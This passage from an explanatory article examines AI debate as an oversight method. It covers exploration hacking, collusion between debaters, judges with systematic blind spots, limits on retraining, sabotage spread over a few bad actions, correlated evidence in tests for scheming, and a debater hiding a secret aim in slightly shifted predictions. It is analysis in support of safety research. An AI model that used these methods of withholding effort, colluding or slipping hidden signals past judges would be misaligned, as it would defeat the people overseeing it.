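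This makes it hard to tell whether training has succeeded. Rewards level off when the debaters have found the best strategy, but also when they have stopped trying new ones. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, neither player changed consistently after the first 40% of training, but a better strategy may still have existed.

An AI might also deliberately avoid a strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a certain counterargument, to hide it from people. Jang, Falck and colleagues conclude in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that sufficiently capable language models could fail this way.

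The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the AI isn't passing up much reward. Such evidence would also help against collusion. If Bob keeps quiet about paper 71, he earns less than he would have by speaking up, so a test for missed reward could expose his silence without anyone working out his motives.

Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward the AI could have found by exploring. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If he still can't lower her reward, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back, though the result would be the same if Bob were holding back. Buhl and colleagues expect that researchers will need new ways to examine a model's internal workings. A complete guarantee would have to cover everything the AI knows and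 could use to win, and that may be nearly as hard as making it honest.

More exploration helps only if the reward is right. If the judge can be fooled, an AI that explores widely will find more ways to fool them. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning can make models more focused on reward as training goes on, so that they may go against their developers' intentions when doing so appears to increase their reward. An AI like this is honest only when honesty is rewarded.

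### Mistakes that don't average out

Suppose two judges each misjudge 5% of papers. The first makes errors at random, so taking the majority verdict from three independent readings cuts the error rate to about 0.7%. The second always misjudges papers that use one particular method, so it repeats the same errors on every reading and the error rate stays at 5%.

Debate can make the second judge's mistakes much more common. The debaters influence which question reaches the judge, so a dishonest Alice can build her case on papers that use that method. Even if Bob finds the false entry, the judge will side with her. A judge who is wrong about 5% of papers could then be wrong in almost every debate. A dishonest Bob can likewise defeat a true claim by steering the debate towards a paper that the judge will wrongly reject.

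*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes a partial remedy. Before the debate, Bob marks a small share of possible questions as ones the judge may get wrong. If one comes up, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

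For example, suppose Bob may mark four of the 99 papers. If Alice correctly counts 66 in support, Bob can cut this to 62, and she keeps her majority. If she correctly counts 52, he can cut this to 48, and she loses. As with the limits on ρ, the judge gives up some true conclusions to protect against errors.

It is hard to decide which set of questions the small share should be measured against. If Bob may mark 5% of all the questions that scientists normally ask, he can mark all 99 papers and defeat any review. He can't do this if he may mark only 5% of the questions that come up in debates, but then a low error rate on ordinary questions is no evidence that people answer 95% of the debate questions correctly. Bob also couldn't write a rule covering every possible question, so the post suggests saving a copy of him and asking the copy about each one.

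Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, though people may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. In their scenario, a model imitates the human judge to save time. The developer therefore has to show both that people judge well and that the model imitates them faithfully.

UK AISI also asks whether training should give more weight to verdicts from confident raters. This can make an average more precise when errors are random, but it could make the average less accurate when confirmation bias makes raters confident in the same mistake. Recchia and colleagues found confirmation bias in people checking AI answers.

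### Retraining and low stakes

An AI that appeared honest in training may behave differently in use, because the questions are new or because it was only pretending. The sketch's solution is for the company to keep judging the AI's answers and actions through debate, and to retrain it at regular intervals.

This works only if the company can afford the mistakes that the AI makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Suppose one bad decision costs at most *D*, the AI makes *k* decisions before retraining catches up, and it makes *T* decisions in all. Christiano argues that with a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an aligned AI should grow no faster than

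D × k × √T.

Four times as many decisions would then only double the limit on the loss. The proof covers learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks.

But a reward from debate isn't perfect, and the trained AI may still get a share ε of its decisions wrong. Buhl and colleagues account for this with a second term, *D* × ε × *T*, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Retraining doesn't remove errors that the judge never notices, and it may entrench some of them. In four test environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found that models could learn harmful shortcuts while their normal scores stayed level or rose, and that some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

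Since nobody can tell what the remaining errors will be, Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take more bad actions than the AI can get away with in one run. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, which is one per run on average, while sabotage needs ten. If the errors were independent, a run would contain ten bad actions about once in nine million runs. But an AI that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average. Retraining during the run could interrupt the sabotage if the debates caught the first few bad actions.

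As an extra check, the company trains a version of the AI to examine the finished paper, holds several debates about the paper, and rejects it if it fails even one. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of missing a false result, ten debates would all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if the judge has a blind spot for that error, all ten will miss it.

Low stakes don't remove the danger either. Christiano describes a world where safeguards prevent any sudden disaster, but things get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. When a single action can do great harm, the last two rows of the table no longer hold. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method to such actions by having the AI generate many options and debating them before it takes one, but they are far from confident that this will work.

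### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper an AI writes is sound, a company can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that uses its current AI to study whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers each report evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but they may all rely on the same theory of why AIs behave as they do.

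Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next AI is scheming. Each paper describes a test that always clears an innocent AI and wrongly clears a scheming one 20% of the time. That 20% combines two risks. There is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case none of the tests can detect scheming. If the theory is true, each test still has its own 11% chance of missing it.

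| | If the ten tests were independent | With the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test misses a scheming AI | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| Chance that the AI is scheming after all ten clear it | 1 in 10 million | 9% |

A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each test has the error rate its paper reports. The mistake is multiplying the ten rates together. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the last figure at about 9%, but one paper using an unrelated method with the same 20% error rate would cut it to 2%.

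Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research. Copies of one model share weights, training data and any faults in the reward they trained on, and they can write far more papers than people can compare. Human reviewers share biases too. A group of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. All ten papers fail together if the next AI gains an ability that they had all ruled out.

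In most debate protocols, the debaters agree on how the parts determine the overall answer and argue about the parts. Here the parts are fine, and the open question is how to combine them. Prover-estimator debate does let Bob say how likely the papers are to be wrong together, but he has to know this, and if he is a copy of the AI that wrote them, he may accept the same theory without question. Pooling evidence to make an argument stable also requires errors to be independent. Bowkis and colleagues add that some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one.

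AI agents can already do useful safety research where this matters less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on problems such as deception and sycophancy, and benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether a fix worked. This avoids relying on a person's overall impression, but someone still has to judge what the benchmark results imply about a future AI.

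Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on which, using the kind of diagram found in other safety cases. They also want to test AIs on predicting related events, and to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them. More unusually, they suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. The new studies would be scored on how well another AI could predict the original conclusions from them alone. This would leave fewer results to combine, but if the original papers all share a false theory, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

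### True statements chosen for another purpose

Suppose a bridge has rusted joints, cracks from overloaded lorries and a design fault, each serious enough to close it. Two AIs debate whether it is unsafe. Alice wants people to blame the maintenance company, so she talks only about the rust. Everything she says is true, and the judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe. Bob has no reason to mention the lorries, because that would strengthen her case.

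The example is adapted from Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater has an official aim, such as winning, and a hidden one. Many different arguments would win, so the debater can choose whichever of them best serves the hidden aim. Formally, she considers only strategies that win often enough and picks the one with the highest value of

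success at the official aim + λ × success at the hidden aim,

where λ is how much she cares about the hidden aim.

Their main result concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts human answers and a random draw turns each prediction into a yes or no. Bob has to tolerate small errors in her predictions, because even honest predictions are estimates. Alice can use this tolerance to reveal something that the debate isn't about, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage. She shifts every prediction up slightly if it did and down slightly if it didn't.

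In the least sensitive case the theorem covers (*K* = 1), she can safely shift each prediction by up to about 0.04 percentage points. Her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 points of the chance that the instructions lead to a yes. The secret can be recovered from the record in the same way that a very slight bias in a coin can be detected from millions of tosses. Until the secret is fully revealed, the information in the record grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps. With the largest safe shift, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A much larger shift would reveal the secret sooner, but Bob would catch it.

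This theorem is about how much information the record contains. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the information or be misled by it, or that AIs trained by debate behave this way. It also doesn't cover the bridge, which is probably the more worrying case because a reader can get Alice's hint from a single page.

To fix this, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's predictions are shifted in one direction over many steps, even if each is close enough by itself. Under the new rule, an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who keeps up a large enough shift wins less than 1% of the time. Checking 256 steps together would catch the largest shift the old rule allowed, and catching a shift a tenth of that size would take 25,600 steps. The judge has to compare Alice's predictions with human answers at all these steps instead of at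 one. Other options are to restrict who can read the transcript, shorten the debate or have Alice report less precise numbers, though each could also affect whether the verdict is right.

None of this would stop Alice from talking only about the rust. In the safety-case sketch, debates cover the AI's individual actions as well as its finished paper, and they can cover whether the paper is informative as well as true. Buhl and colleagues accept that these debates might still miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. In the bridge debate, the judge could ask for every cause of the damage, but only if they realized that the cause mattered.
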